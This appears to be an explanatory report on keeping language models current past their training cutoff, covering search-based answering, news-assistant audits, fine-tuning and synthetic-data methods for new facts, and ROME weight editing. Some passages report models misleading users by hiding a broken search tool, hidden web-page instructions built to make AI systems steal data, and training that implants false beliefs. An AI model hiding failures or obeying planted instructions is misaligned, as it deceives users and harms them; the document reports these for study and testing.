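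Newer models do better, but the top score has risen slowly. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro led the search test in March 2026 with 86%, two points above Gemini 3 Pro. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* advises caution about the rankings because Google built the test and competes in it. The test also provides little evidence about the knowledge cutoff, since Cheng and colleagues kept only questions whose answers were unlikely to change within five years.

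### From a question to a cited answer

A chatbot that searches has to get several steps right, as in the earlier example of a user who asks for a summary of Germany's position on a treaty.

1. The model decides whether to search. If it thinks it already knows the position, it may write the summary from its weights and name Scholz as chancellor.
2. It writes a query. If the query is "Scholz treaty position", the search will mostly return pages from when Scholz was in office.
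3. A search engine ranks the pages, and the system puts the top few, or extracts from them, in the context window. An old article that many sites link to may rank above a newer one.
4. The model reads the pages and picks out what bears on the question.
5. It writes an answer, searches again or declines.
6. It attaches citations to its claims.

Even if each step usually works, the errors add up. Suppose the search finds the right page for 90% of questions, and the model reads that page correctly 95% of the time. When the search fails, the model guesses wrongly half the time and declines to answer otherwise. Misreading then causes wrong answers to 4.5% of questions (0.9 × 0.05) and guessing to another 5% (0.1 × 0.5), for a total of 9.5%. The table shows what would happen if a developer improved one step.

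| System | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 85.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Finds the right page 99% of the time | 94 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Never misreads the right page | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Always declines when the page is missing | 85.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

Teaching the model to decline to answer removes the most errors, but only better searching or reading produces more right answers. Questions that need several facts are much harder. If a question needs three facts and the system looks up each one separately, it gets all three right only about 63% of the time.

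### Answering from incomplete documents

A search often returns pages that are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied what models do in that case. They call a context sufficient if it has enough information to support a plausible, definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille.

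A context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false. A 2023 article calling Scholz the chancellor could therefore count as sufficient for a question about who holds the office now. Joren and colleagues defined the term this way so that a system could apply it without knowing the right answer.

The study used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient. On 115 difficult examples, its labels agreed with people's 93% of the time. The study then found that many of the contexts supplied with three sets of questions were insufficient, including 55% of those in Musique, whose questions take two to four steps.

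Models declined to answer less often when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents answered some of the questions. But when the documents didn't contain enough information, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined. They also made errors when the information was sufficient, so a better search engine would not have prevented every error.

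When the context was insufficient, the leading models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly, by combining the documents with what they already knew or by guessing well, so making a model decline all such questions would be a mistake. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from two signals: whether the context was sufficient and how confident the language model was. Declining the riskiest questions raised accuracy on the rest by 2–10%. The language models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at choosing when to decline.

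Models can also make mistakes when they have the whole document. In another part of the FACTS suite, a model has to answer a request using only a supplied text of up to 32,000 tokens. A response passes if it properly addresses the request and the text supports all its claims. The best of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 74% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, which led on both closed-book and search questions, passed 69% of the time. These scores are rough, because the two models that judged the responses agreed with human raters only 76% and 72% of the time, but finding a page and reporting it faithfully are still clearly separate skills.

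### Facts that keep changing

Some facts change so often that a page can be out of date within a day. Larry Ellison became the world's richest person on 10 September 2025, and Elon Musk took the title back on 11 September. Liu and colleagues used Wikipedia to collect such changes in ten areas, including company leadership and sports coaching, and stored each one with its date. They wrote four kinds of questions about changing facts:

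- historical questions about events before 2024, such as who was richest in March 2014
- questions about a single date in 2024 or 2025
- questions about several dates, such as who held the title at any point in 2024
- questions that combine several sources, such as which company's rising share price cost Musk the title on 10 September 2025

They also asked general-knowledge questions to check whether each method did wider damage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1, the smallest of their three models and the only one on which they tried every method.

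| Method | Historical | One date | Several dates | Several sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 46 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Best knowledge-editing method | 47 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning on the new facts | 35 | 71 | 4 | 10 |
| One search | 11 | 80 | 40 | 17 |
| Repeated searches | 6 | 65 | 47 | 32 |
| Chronos | 50 | 92 | 64 | 61 |

Knowledge editing, which changes selected weights to replace a stored fact, barely helped. Fine-tuning taught the model many single facts but not how to combine them. A single search beat fine-tuning on all three kinds of recent question. Repeated searches did slightly worse than fine-tuning on questions about one date but much better on the other two kinds. Both search methods still failed on most questions that required several facts.

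Chronos is Liu and colleagues' own method. It works out which people or organisations a question is about and what period it covers, then favours facts from around that period. Ordinary ranking is poor at this because it relies on similarity of meaning, and sentences about two different years can look nearly identical. Chronos gives each stored fact the score

$$\text{Score} = \alpha \cdot \text{sim} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

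Here $\text{sim}$ is the similarity between the fact and the query, $\Delta$ is the time between the fact's date and the period in question, $\tau$ sets how quickly relevance fades, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between similarity and date.

Suppose someone asks who was German chancellor in June 2025, with $\alpha$ set at 0.5 and $\tau$ at 30 days. A November 2023 item about Scholz has a similarity of 0.9, and a 6 May 2025 item about Merz has a similarity of 0.8. On similarity alone, the Scholz item ranks first. With dates included, the Scholz item scores 0.45, because its date is so far from June 2025 that the second term is almost zero. The Merz item is only 26 days too early and scores 0.61, so it ranks first.

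Chronos then arranges the facts on a timeline, asks the model to add relevant earlier events from memory, and looks for anything missing. Finally, it gives the model the overall timeline and a separate one for each person or organisation. Without the separate timelines, GPT-4o's score on questions with several sources fell from 71% to 51%.

The results probably overstate how well Chronos works. Liu and colleagues designed both the method and the test. Their collection consists of short, dated statements, while real web pages are long and often undated. Chronos still got about a third of the questions about several dates wrong with every model. The other two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old by now.

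### When a document and the weights disagree

Ordinary search made the models much worse at historical questions. GPT-4o's score fell from 61% to 7% with repeated searches. The percentages imply 111 historical questions, so its right answers fell from 68 to 8. With repeated searches, it therefore missed at least 60 questions that it could answer from its weights.

This test exaggerates the danger, because its document collection contained nothing from before 2024, whereas a web search would have found pages about 2014. The scoring also doesn't distinguish a false name from a reply that the answer isn't in the documents. But the result shows how easily irrelevant text can keep a model from giving an answer it would otherwise get right. Having the model write out what it learned in training made the most difference here. Without that step, GPT-4o's score on historical questions under Chronos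 dropped from 64% to 6%.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and keep its old answer when the document is right. In the News Integrity study, Copilot's response to a Dutch broadcaster gave Francis as the current pope, then added that he "died on April 21, 2025", citing the same Wikipedia page for both statements. Copilot had evidently retrieved the news of his death but didn't update its answer.

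No fixed rule for choosing between a fetched page and the model's memory will work for every question. Suppose the page names the right office-holder 95% of the time and the model's memory does so 70% of the time, because offices change hands. If their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right, the page is right about 89% of the time. Now suppose the question is about 2014, the model's memory is right 90% of the time, and an irrelevant page from 2025 names the right person 5% of the time. Under the same assumptions, memory is right more than 99% of the time. The choice should therefore depend on whether the fact could have changed and whether the page covers the right period.

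### When the search tool doesn't work

Sometimes a model can't search because its search tool is broken. It should then tell the user, who may otherwise assume the answer comes from a current page. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra does this by giving it tasks that would normally require a search while the tool was unavailable. A model failed if its final message didn't mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

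This is a large improvement between two models that OpenAI released in the same year, which suggests that training can greatly reduce this kind of error. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that discourage such deception in its products, so ChatGPT users should see fewer failures from either model. The test doesn't cover searches that run normally but return poor results. These are probably more common, and they are harder for a model to detect because there is no error message.

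### Audits of search assistants

Two large audits in 2025 tested products that people were using to find news. In one, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify a news article from an excerpt. Columbia Journalism Review described the test in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in the first three results.

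Fortune (2025) reported that AI search tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of 1,600 test queries. According to Government Technology, the error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, and ChatGPT Search got 134 of its 200 queries wrong. The tools rarely declined to answer, and some invented web addresses. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones.

Some of the publishers block the programs that AI companies use to collect pages, so a tool may not have been allowed to read the article. That would excuse it for not finding the article, but not for naming a different one. The audit tested only citation, so a tool could describe the news correctly and still fail because it gave the wrong link.

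In the News Integrity study, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, broadcasters' journalists collected and marked 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. According to the EBU, they found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was sourcing (31%), which includes claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no source. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers and missing context in 14%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%.

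The 20% figure is closer to the share of answers that were false than the 45% figure, which is easy to misread that way. The questions also included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Most people would not add this instruction, and it may have made sourcing harder.

The assistants had improved since the BBC's first round in December 2024. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, even though the first round had used paid or business versions of some of the products. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but that difference could be due to chance because the two rounds had only 362 and 237 answers.

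The assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of the questions. The EBU's report cites a similar result from NewsGuard's tests, in which chatbots declined 31% of questions about the news in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had begun to search the web. NewsGuard attributed an increase in false answers to this change. Joren and colleagues' results fit that explanation, since the models they tested also became more willing to answer once they had something to read.

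These audits are more than a year old, and the products have changed a great deal since. The broadcasters said in 2025 that they were looking for ways to continue the study on a rolling basis, but the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The NPR test and Full Fact's audit, which found chatbots presenting outdated figures as current, are more recent. Neither repeats the earlier method, so their results can't show how much the error rates have fallen.

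### Errors of the model and errors of the sources

The EBU's examples show that a model can misreport a source that is correct. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. It also listed "fentanyl-related items" among the goods covered by American tariffs, but according to the page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

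Copilot's answer about bird flu had a different problem. It said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The article was presumably right at the time, and Copilot repeated it accurately, but it chose a page almost 20 years old and didn't take the date into account. Gemini made a similar mistake when it used a satirical radio programme to answer whether Musk had made a Nazi salute.

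A source is at fault only if it is itself wrong. If 2% of the pages in the earlier example state something false and the model repeats it, that adds about 1.7 percentage points to the 9.5% of questions answered wrongly. Reading the pages more accurately would not prevent these errors. The model would have to compare sources or recognise an unreliable one, as the chatbots in the NPR test mostly did.

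Some pages also contain hidden instructions meant to take control of AI systems that read them. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 such attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks were designed to cause harmful actions such as stealing data, rather than false answers. A model that reads only its user's words is much less exposed to them.

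Most users don't open the cited pages, though doing so should help them catch all these errors. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. A wrong citation can even mislead readers by making an invented claim look supported.

### What search can replace and how to test it

Search largely removes the limit that the training cutoff sets on simple questions, provided that someone has published the answer and the system can reach it. For obscure facts, the search engine needs to find the fact only once, which is usually a much easier condition to meet than frequent appearance in the training text. However, accuracy then depends on publishers, search rankings and which sites allow access. If nobody has published a person's birthday, the right response is still "I don't know."

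Search helps least when nothing prompts the model to check a fact, as with the chancellor's name in the treaty summary. Checking every such detail would make answers slow and expensive. None of the tests above measures how often models fail to search when they need to, because nearly all of them use direct questions about the fact being tested.

Researchers could measure how much of the problem search solves by giving one current model the same questions under four conditions: without search, with its normal search tool, with the right page supplied, and with the right page alongside an outdated one. If the model got 40% of the questions wrong without search, 12% with search and 5% with the right page, about seven points of the remaining error would come from failing to find the right page and five from misreading it. The fourth condition would show how well the model handles conflicts between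 current and outdated pages.

Half of the test questions should ask for a fact directly, and half should involve it only as a detail in a longer task. Some should have no published answer, so that declining is the right response. Researchers could then repeat the test every month on newly changed facts without changing the model's weights. If the error rate with search stayed level on both kinds of question as the model aged, search would have made up for the training cutoff. If it rose only on the longer tasks, the remaining problem would be that the model doesn't search when it needs to.

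## Whether further training can add new facts reliably

A model that had learned in training that Merz is Germany's chancellor could write the summary of Germany's treaty position without searching for his name. A developer can try to teach a model the name by training it further on newer text. Early experiments suggested that this works badly, because models learned new facts slowly and became less accurate about old ones. Newer methods do much better, mainly by presenting each fact in many forms, but the models still miss a large share of the new facts.

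### The early evidence

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first separated the facts that PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model without post-training, already knew from those it didn't. The model answered each short question, such as "Where is Paris located?", 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt. The researchers classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions and answers, with the share of unknown facts ranging from none to all.

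The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. They did best on other questions after five to ten passes through the training set, when they had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. With more training they learned the rest, and their accuracy on other questions fell. In the copy that trained only on unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, that copy's accuracy fell from 96% to 56%.

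Across all the copies, accuracy on other questions roughly followed a simple formula:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half of the training set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half has a predicted accuracy of about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well lowers the predicted accuracy to about 36.4%.

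The harm also spread to other kinds of fact. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make a model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues think that such training teaches a model to give answers that have no basis in what it knows. According to earlier research described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), the harm may also arise because learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more probable, even in unrelated text.

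Stopping training early prevented most of the harm, as did replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". Neither helps a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts. But the experiment used one model and taught facts only as short questions and answers. The harm was also much smaller with a natural mixture of known and unknown facts, where accuracy fell from 43.5% to 41.8%.

### Why one sentence is not enough

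A language model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Researchers call this the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. For example, training a model on "Friedrich Merz is the chancellor of Germany" makes it more likely to complete "Friedrich Merz is" with "the chancellor of Germany". But the training may do little to make the model complete "The chancellor of Germany is" with "Friedrich Merz", which it needs to do when a user asks who the chancellor is. The reversal curse causes little trouble with famous facts, because people write them in both orders.

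A model trained on a single sentence can also learn to predict it well by memorising the sequence of words, without connecting the fact to anything else. It might complete "Merz took office on 6 May" correctly and still be unable to say when Scholz's term ended. If hundreds of texts express the fact differently, memorising each one is harder than learning what they have in common. According to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024), a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. A recent event, or one described only in a company's internal memo, may have just a few.

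### Rewriting documents before training

Yang and colleagues therefore had a language model write the missing variations. They started with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total, and followed three steps:

1. GPT-4 lists the important people, places and ideas in a document.
2. For pairs and groups of three items on the list, it writes a passage about how they are related, based on the document.
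3. A smaller model, Llama 3 with eight billion weights, trains on these passages, mixed with general web text to limit forgetting.

The passages came to 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as in the originals. The researchers then tested Llama on 4,609 four-option questions about the documents.

| Llama 3 8B | Right (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5 |
| Trained on the passages | 56.2 |
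| No further training, with retrieval | 60.4 |
| Trained on the passages, with retrieval | 62.6 |

Training on the passages gave about 80% of the improvement that retrieval did, and combining the two worked best. Training on the original documents made Llama worse. Training on paraphrases of them helped, but the benefit of adding more paraphrases shrank quickly.

The passages help by stating connections that the documents leave implicit. If one chapter links a character to a town and another links the town to a crime, a model trained on the chapters may learn both links without connecting the character to the crime. A passage about the character and the crime makes the connection explicit. The method is limited because rewriting can't supply a fact that doesn't follow from the documents.

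The results ease the worry about hallucination somewhat. When the researchers asked for longer summaries of the documents from memory, a model trained on the originals added many false claims and few important true ones. The model trained on the synthetic passages added more true claims and only slightly more false ones. However, its accuracy on the questions rose by about the same amount each time the synthetic text doubled, so each further point required more additional text than the last.

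### Letting the model choose how to study

Active reading, which Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, makes the rewriting more varied. A model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, writing quiz questions or comparing a concept with a familiar one. It then applies each suggestion separately to produce new text, and a model trains on the results. In one version, the prompt also describes the test used to evaluate the trained model.

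The researchers trained the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on about four billion words from each method. One test used 3,449 SimpleQA questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the other used questions about companies' financial reports.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Wikipedia questions: right (%) | Financial questions: right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7 | 6 |
| Original documents, repeated | 16 | 10 |
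| Paraphrases | 26 | 18 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 48 | 17 |
| Active reading | 63 | 27 |
| Active reading, with the test described | 66 | 25 |
| No further training, right document supplied | 66 | 44 |

On the Wikipedia questions, active reading did as well as supplying the right document. This was partly because the small model read the documents poorly. A post-trained Llama with 70 billion weights got 91% right with the same documents. On the financial questions, many of which require calculation or reasoning, supplying the document worked much better than active reading.

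Active reading's advantage over synthetic questions and answers doesn't come from covering more facts. In a sample of 100 test questions, the synthetic questions and answers contained slightly more of the answers than active reading did, but they were also more repetitive. This fits the idea that a model needs variety to learn a fact.

Adding up to 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, still less than 2% of the encyclopedia, substantially lowered the model's recall on the original questions. Lin and colleagues recovered much of the loss by making larger changes to the weights at each training step and mixing in far more general text. One version trained with too little general text named Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 winner of an award he won in a different year. An update on office-holders could easily produce the same kind of error, because the model would also have to learn which name belongs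 to which date.

The largest test used a trillion tokens generated from six million Wikipedia articles, or roughly 170,000 tokens per article. The model trained four times over on this text and an equal amount of general text, and its score on the full SimpleQA test rose from 7% to 23.5%, beating the 17% scored by a version of Llama with 50 times as many weights. But it still failed more than three-quarters of the questions after training on text generated from the whole encyclopedia.

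### Whether a model uses what it has learned

A model that answers direct questions correctly may still ignore a new fact in a longer task. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined this using synthetic document fine-tuning, which teaches a statement through documents that take it for granted. They used false statements, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The method has four steps:

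1. The researchers describe, over several paragraphs, a world in which the statement is true, including reasons and consequences.
2. A language model picks kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then plans, writes and revises documents of each kind.
3. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the ordinary pages, the trained model tends to bring up the statement in unrelated conversations.
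4. A post-trained model learns to predict the mixture, as in pretraining.

Researchers taught 24 statements to copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, one statement per copy. The copies generally used what they had learned. One copy, taught a false baking temperature for cakes, used that temperature when writing software for a smart oven. The false temperature also affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner.

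The copies also kept to most of the statements when a prompt said that their training had included something false, and when Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the statements for four turns. In a separate test on Qwen 3, longer reasoning before an answer made almost no difference. Stating the falsehood in the prompt worked about as well as training on practical tasks, but models often abandoned the falsehood when challenged. Editing selected weights directly did badly on nearly every test.

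The method was less reliable for statements that contradict basic science. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to find the errors in a text. A change of chancellor contradicts no such principle, so it should be easier to teach. The best evidence for this is that the models were easily taught plausible false statements about events before the cutoff, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022, even though their earlier training text contradicted these statements. Results for events after the cutoff are less informative, because Llama often favoured the false version before further training.

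If the new text contains a false report, successful training may lead the model to apply it widely and keep asserting it when corrected. The training can also go too far. Slocum and colleagues found that, after training, a probe for truth classified the original fact as false for most statements. That is right when a developer is correcting an error but wrong when recording a change of office, since it is still true that Scholz was chancellor in 2023. Training documents for an update therefore need to include the period when each fact was true.

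### Updating on a year of web pages

These methods teach a chosen set of documents. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (September 2026), Öncel, Ali and colleagues instead continued pretraining six open models, with one to eight billion weights, on web pages collected after each model's cutoff. They used two collections of educational pages, one with 40 billion tokens and the other with 6 billion tokens of higher quality. They tested the models on true-or-false and four-option questions generated from daily news, using a score between 0 and 1 that gives each possible answer equal weight.

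| Model | Change on events after the cutoff | Change on events before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Gemma 3 1B | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Öncel and colleagues report that five of the six models improved on older events as well as newer ones, although the change for Llama 3.1 rounds to zero. They think the models kept their older knowledge because 60–70% of the addresses in each new collection had appeared in earlier ones, so training repeated a lot of old material. For most models, the smaller collection worked as well as the larger one.

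Individual answers changed more than the averages show. On true-or-false questions about older events, OLMo 2 1B went from wrong to right on 20% and from right to wrong on another 12%. Across all the training runs, models lost about 0.6 right answers for each one they gained. Some of these changes must be luck, because a model that guessed on true-or-false questions both before and after the update would gain 25% and lose 25% without learning or forgetting anything.

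It is less clear how many new facts the models learned. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions about pages published after the last training data. The models could not have read about these events, yet their scores rose by an average of 0.028, compared with 0.043 on the main questions about newer events. The researchers attribute this gain to more current background knowledge and better reasoning about recent events. That may be right, but it suggests that learning particular events accounts for only part of the main result. Training the same models on an equal amount of older text would help show how much. None of the updated models answered more than 53% of the four-option questions about newer events correctly, so they were still far from reliable about the news.

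Repeated updates did not make forgetting worse. After Llama 3.2 3B trained on three successive six-month collections, its score on older events was 0.535, compared with 0.536 at the start. On events from the first half of 2025, it did about as well as a copy trained on everything at once.

### Testing on events that haven't happened

Real news makes it hard to tell what a model learned from an update, because later models may already have been trained on it. Researchers sometimes avoid this by changing established facts, such as by moving the United Kingdom to Oceania, but such a change conflicts with everything else a model has learned about the country. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, September 2026) instead uses invented but plausible events for 2030 to 2035, including a World Cup, elections and a typhoon that causes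 floods in Okinawa. A language model drafted the events from the structure of real ones, and human reviewers checked them for consistency, editing about 35% of the people, places and other items in them.

The researchers then used a method called Synapse to teach the events to three small models. They trained the models to predict news articles that GPT-4.1 wrote about each event. GPT-4.1 also wrote questions, each with a good answer and a bad one, and the researchers trained the models to prefer the good answers. Bad answers were outdated, made up or needlessly evasive. For questions that nobody could answer, the good answer was to decline. Half of the answer pairs came from a general collection, to preserve the models' other skills.

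| Model | Facts in the prompt: right (%) | Synapse: right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 74 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 58 | 65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54 | 79 |

These results are for 542 new facts. Synapse's advantage came mostly from questions about the consequences of events, such as how a disaster would affect the local economy. With the facts in the prompt, models got only 33% of these right and declined to answer 44%. Putting the facts in the prompt worked better on questions about a single fact, with 91% right. Synapse often got exact numbers wrong, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Adding ten retrieved facts to the prompt fixed this, and Synapse combined with retrieval did better than either method alone.

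Synapse's models had also been trained to answer questions about consequences, so the comparison partly measures the effect of that practice. Zheng and colleagues point out that simpler fine-tuning on the same synthetic material did no better than putting the facts in the prompt, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain. But an answer to these questions counted as correct if it named one relevant event and the correct trend, which is easier than recalling a date or a name.

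### What an update costs

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through later training. It happens because many facts and skills share the same weights, so a change that teaches one fact can disturb others. Zucchet and colleagues saw a severe case in their small model. Forgetting is less severe in updates on large web collections because those collections repeat old material. A company training a model on its own files has no such overlap, so it has to mix in general text.

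An update can also damage what the model learned in post-training. The table shows how Llama 3.1 changed after learning the 542 fictional facts, with and without the general question pairs.

| Test | Before (%) | Event data only (%) | With general pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 33 | 27 | 31 |
| Following unusual instructions (IFBench) | 23 | 14 | 25 |
| Declining unanswerable questions | 81 | 69 | 83 |

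The general pairs reversed most of the damage to Llama. They helped less with OLMo 3, which declined 77% of the unanswerable questions before the update and 66% afterwards. An update that adds facts can therefore also make a model more likely to make up answers.

A developer can instead update the base model and then repeat the post-training. Öncel and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, and both kept much of what they had gained from the update. A further stage of training on preferred answers helped OLMo 2 and slightly hurt Llama 3.1.

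The amount of computation used for further training varies greatly. The next table compares three amounts of further training with the original pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B, which used about 15 trillion tokens. The last column gives the number of searches that would use as much computation as the further training, assuming that each search adds 2,000 tokens to the context and that training takes three times as much computation per token as reading.

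| Further training | Tokens | Share of original pretraining | Equivalent searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller web collection | 6 billion | 0.04% | 9 million |
| Larger web collection | 40 billion | 0.3% | 60 million |
| Active reading of all Wikipedia | 8 trillion | 53% | 12 billion |

A popular chatbot could handle nine million searches in a day, so a modest update is cheap compared with running searches. The estimate leaves out writing synthetic text, repeating post-training and testing the new model, and the testing may well take longer than the training. The developer has to recheck the model's accuracy on old facts, willingness to decline, honesty and safety. Errors are also harder to remove. A search engine can drop a false page immediately, but once a false report has affected the weights, the developer has to train and test the model again.

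### When to train and when to search

Search is better than further training for facts that change often, exact figures and anything that needs a citation. It is also better for a fact that few people will ask about, since training on it would take hundreds of passages. Liu and colleagues' experiments on changing facts also support using search.

Further training is more useful when a body of knowledge is large, fairly stable and relevant to many tasks. A law firm's model, for example, might need to apply a statute that the user hasn't mentioned, when nothing prompts a search. Training also suits devices without a connection, and questions that depend on the relationships among many facts. In the experiments, models trained on the material also made better use of the documents they retrieved, which supports combining training with retrieval where both are possible.

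In the chancellor example, this means the developer trains the model on the change of government at the next update, and the model searches whenever the exact name matters. The update would make the model more likely to write "Merz" in the treaty summary, where it might not search. But it would not guarantee the right name, and it would not cover a change that happened the following week.

### A test on a frontier model

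Most of these experiments used models with eight billion weights or fewer, and larger models could do better or worse. They have more room for new facts, but they may be harder to change if they have had a lot of pretraining. Öncel and colleagues found smaller gains in models trained on more tokens per weight, although Llama 3.1 8B didn't fit the pattern and six models are too few to establish it.

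A developer could test whether further training adds new facts reliably by making three copies of a leading model before post-training. One would stay as it was. Another would train on a year of newer text, including rewritten accounts of the important events. The third would train on the same amount of text from before the cutoff, to show how much of any improvement comes from extra training alone. All three would then get identical post-training, and researchers would test each with and without search.

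The newer text should include a few hundred fictional events, which the model could not have learned about elsewhere, and the developer should never release the copy trained on them. The test should include direct questions, long tasks that involve a changed fact only in passing, questions about who held an office before the change, and questions with no available answer. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 answers from each copy.

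The most important comparison is between the copies that can search. If the updated copy made fewer errors on the long tasks than both of the others, and no more errors elsewhere, regular updates would be worth their cost even for a chatbot with a good search engine. If the updated copy did better only when search was turned off, developers could leave the weights unchanged between major releases and work on getting models to search when they should.

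## Whether a deployed model can keep learning

A developer that retrains a model once a year leaves it out of date for most of that year. Researchers have tried to keep models current by changing single facts in the weights, or by letting a system learn while people use it. Changing one fact is now fairly easy, but it is much harder to change everything that follows from that fact, or to make thousands of changes without losing the earlier ones.

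### Changing one fact in the weights

The best-known method of knowledge editing is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), basing it on an experiment about where models recall facts.

In "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022), Meng et al. gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then added noise to the model's representation of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Next, they restored the original activations in one place at a time. Restoring a single middle layer at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points, mostly through the feed-forward layers.

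ROME treats one weight matrix in such a layer, $W$, as a store of keys and values. The key is the vector of activations that enters the matrix when the model reads a name. The value is the vector that comes out. Suppose Acme, an invented company, replaces its chief executive, Anna Berg, with Tom Reyes. An edit takes three steps:

1. Find the key, $k_*$. The program runs the model on "Acme" after 50 short pieces of random text and averages the activations that enter $W$ at the end of the name.
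2. Find the new value, $v_*$. The program searches for an output that makes the model complete "The chief executive of Acme is" with "Tom Reyes", while changing its predictions after "Acme is a" as little as possible.
3. Change the matrix so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$.

The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that the layer usually receives. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text. The change has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as intended.

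The same equation shows the side effects. For any other key $k$, the output moves in the same direction, scaled by

$$\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

If this ratio is 0.02 for a rival company's name, the edit to Acme changes the rival's value by 2% as much as it changes Acme's. ROME uses $C$ to keep such effects small for keys the layer usually receives.

On GPT-J, which has six billion weights, ROME made a false new answer more probable than the true one in 99.9% of tests, and in 99.1% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable than the false one 79% of the time, compared with 83% before the edit. But the edits worked in only one direction, much like the reversal curse in fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to study how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them.

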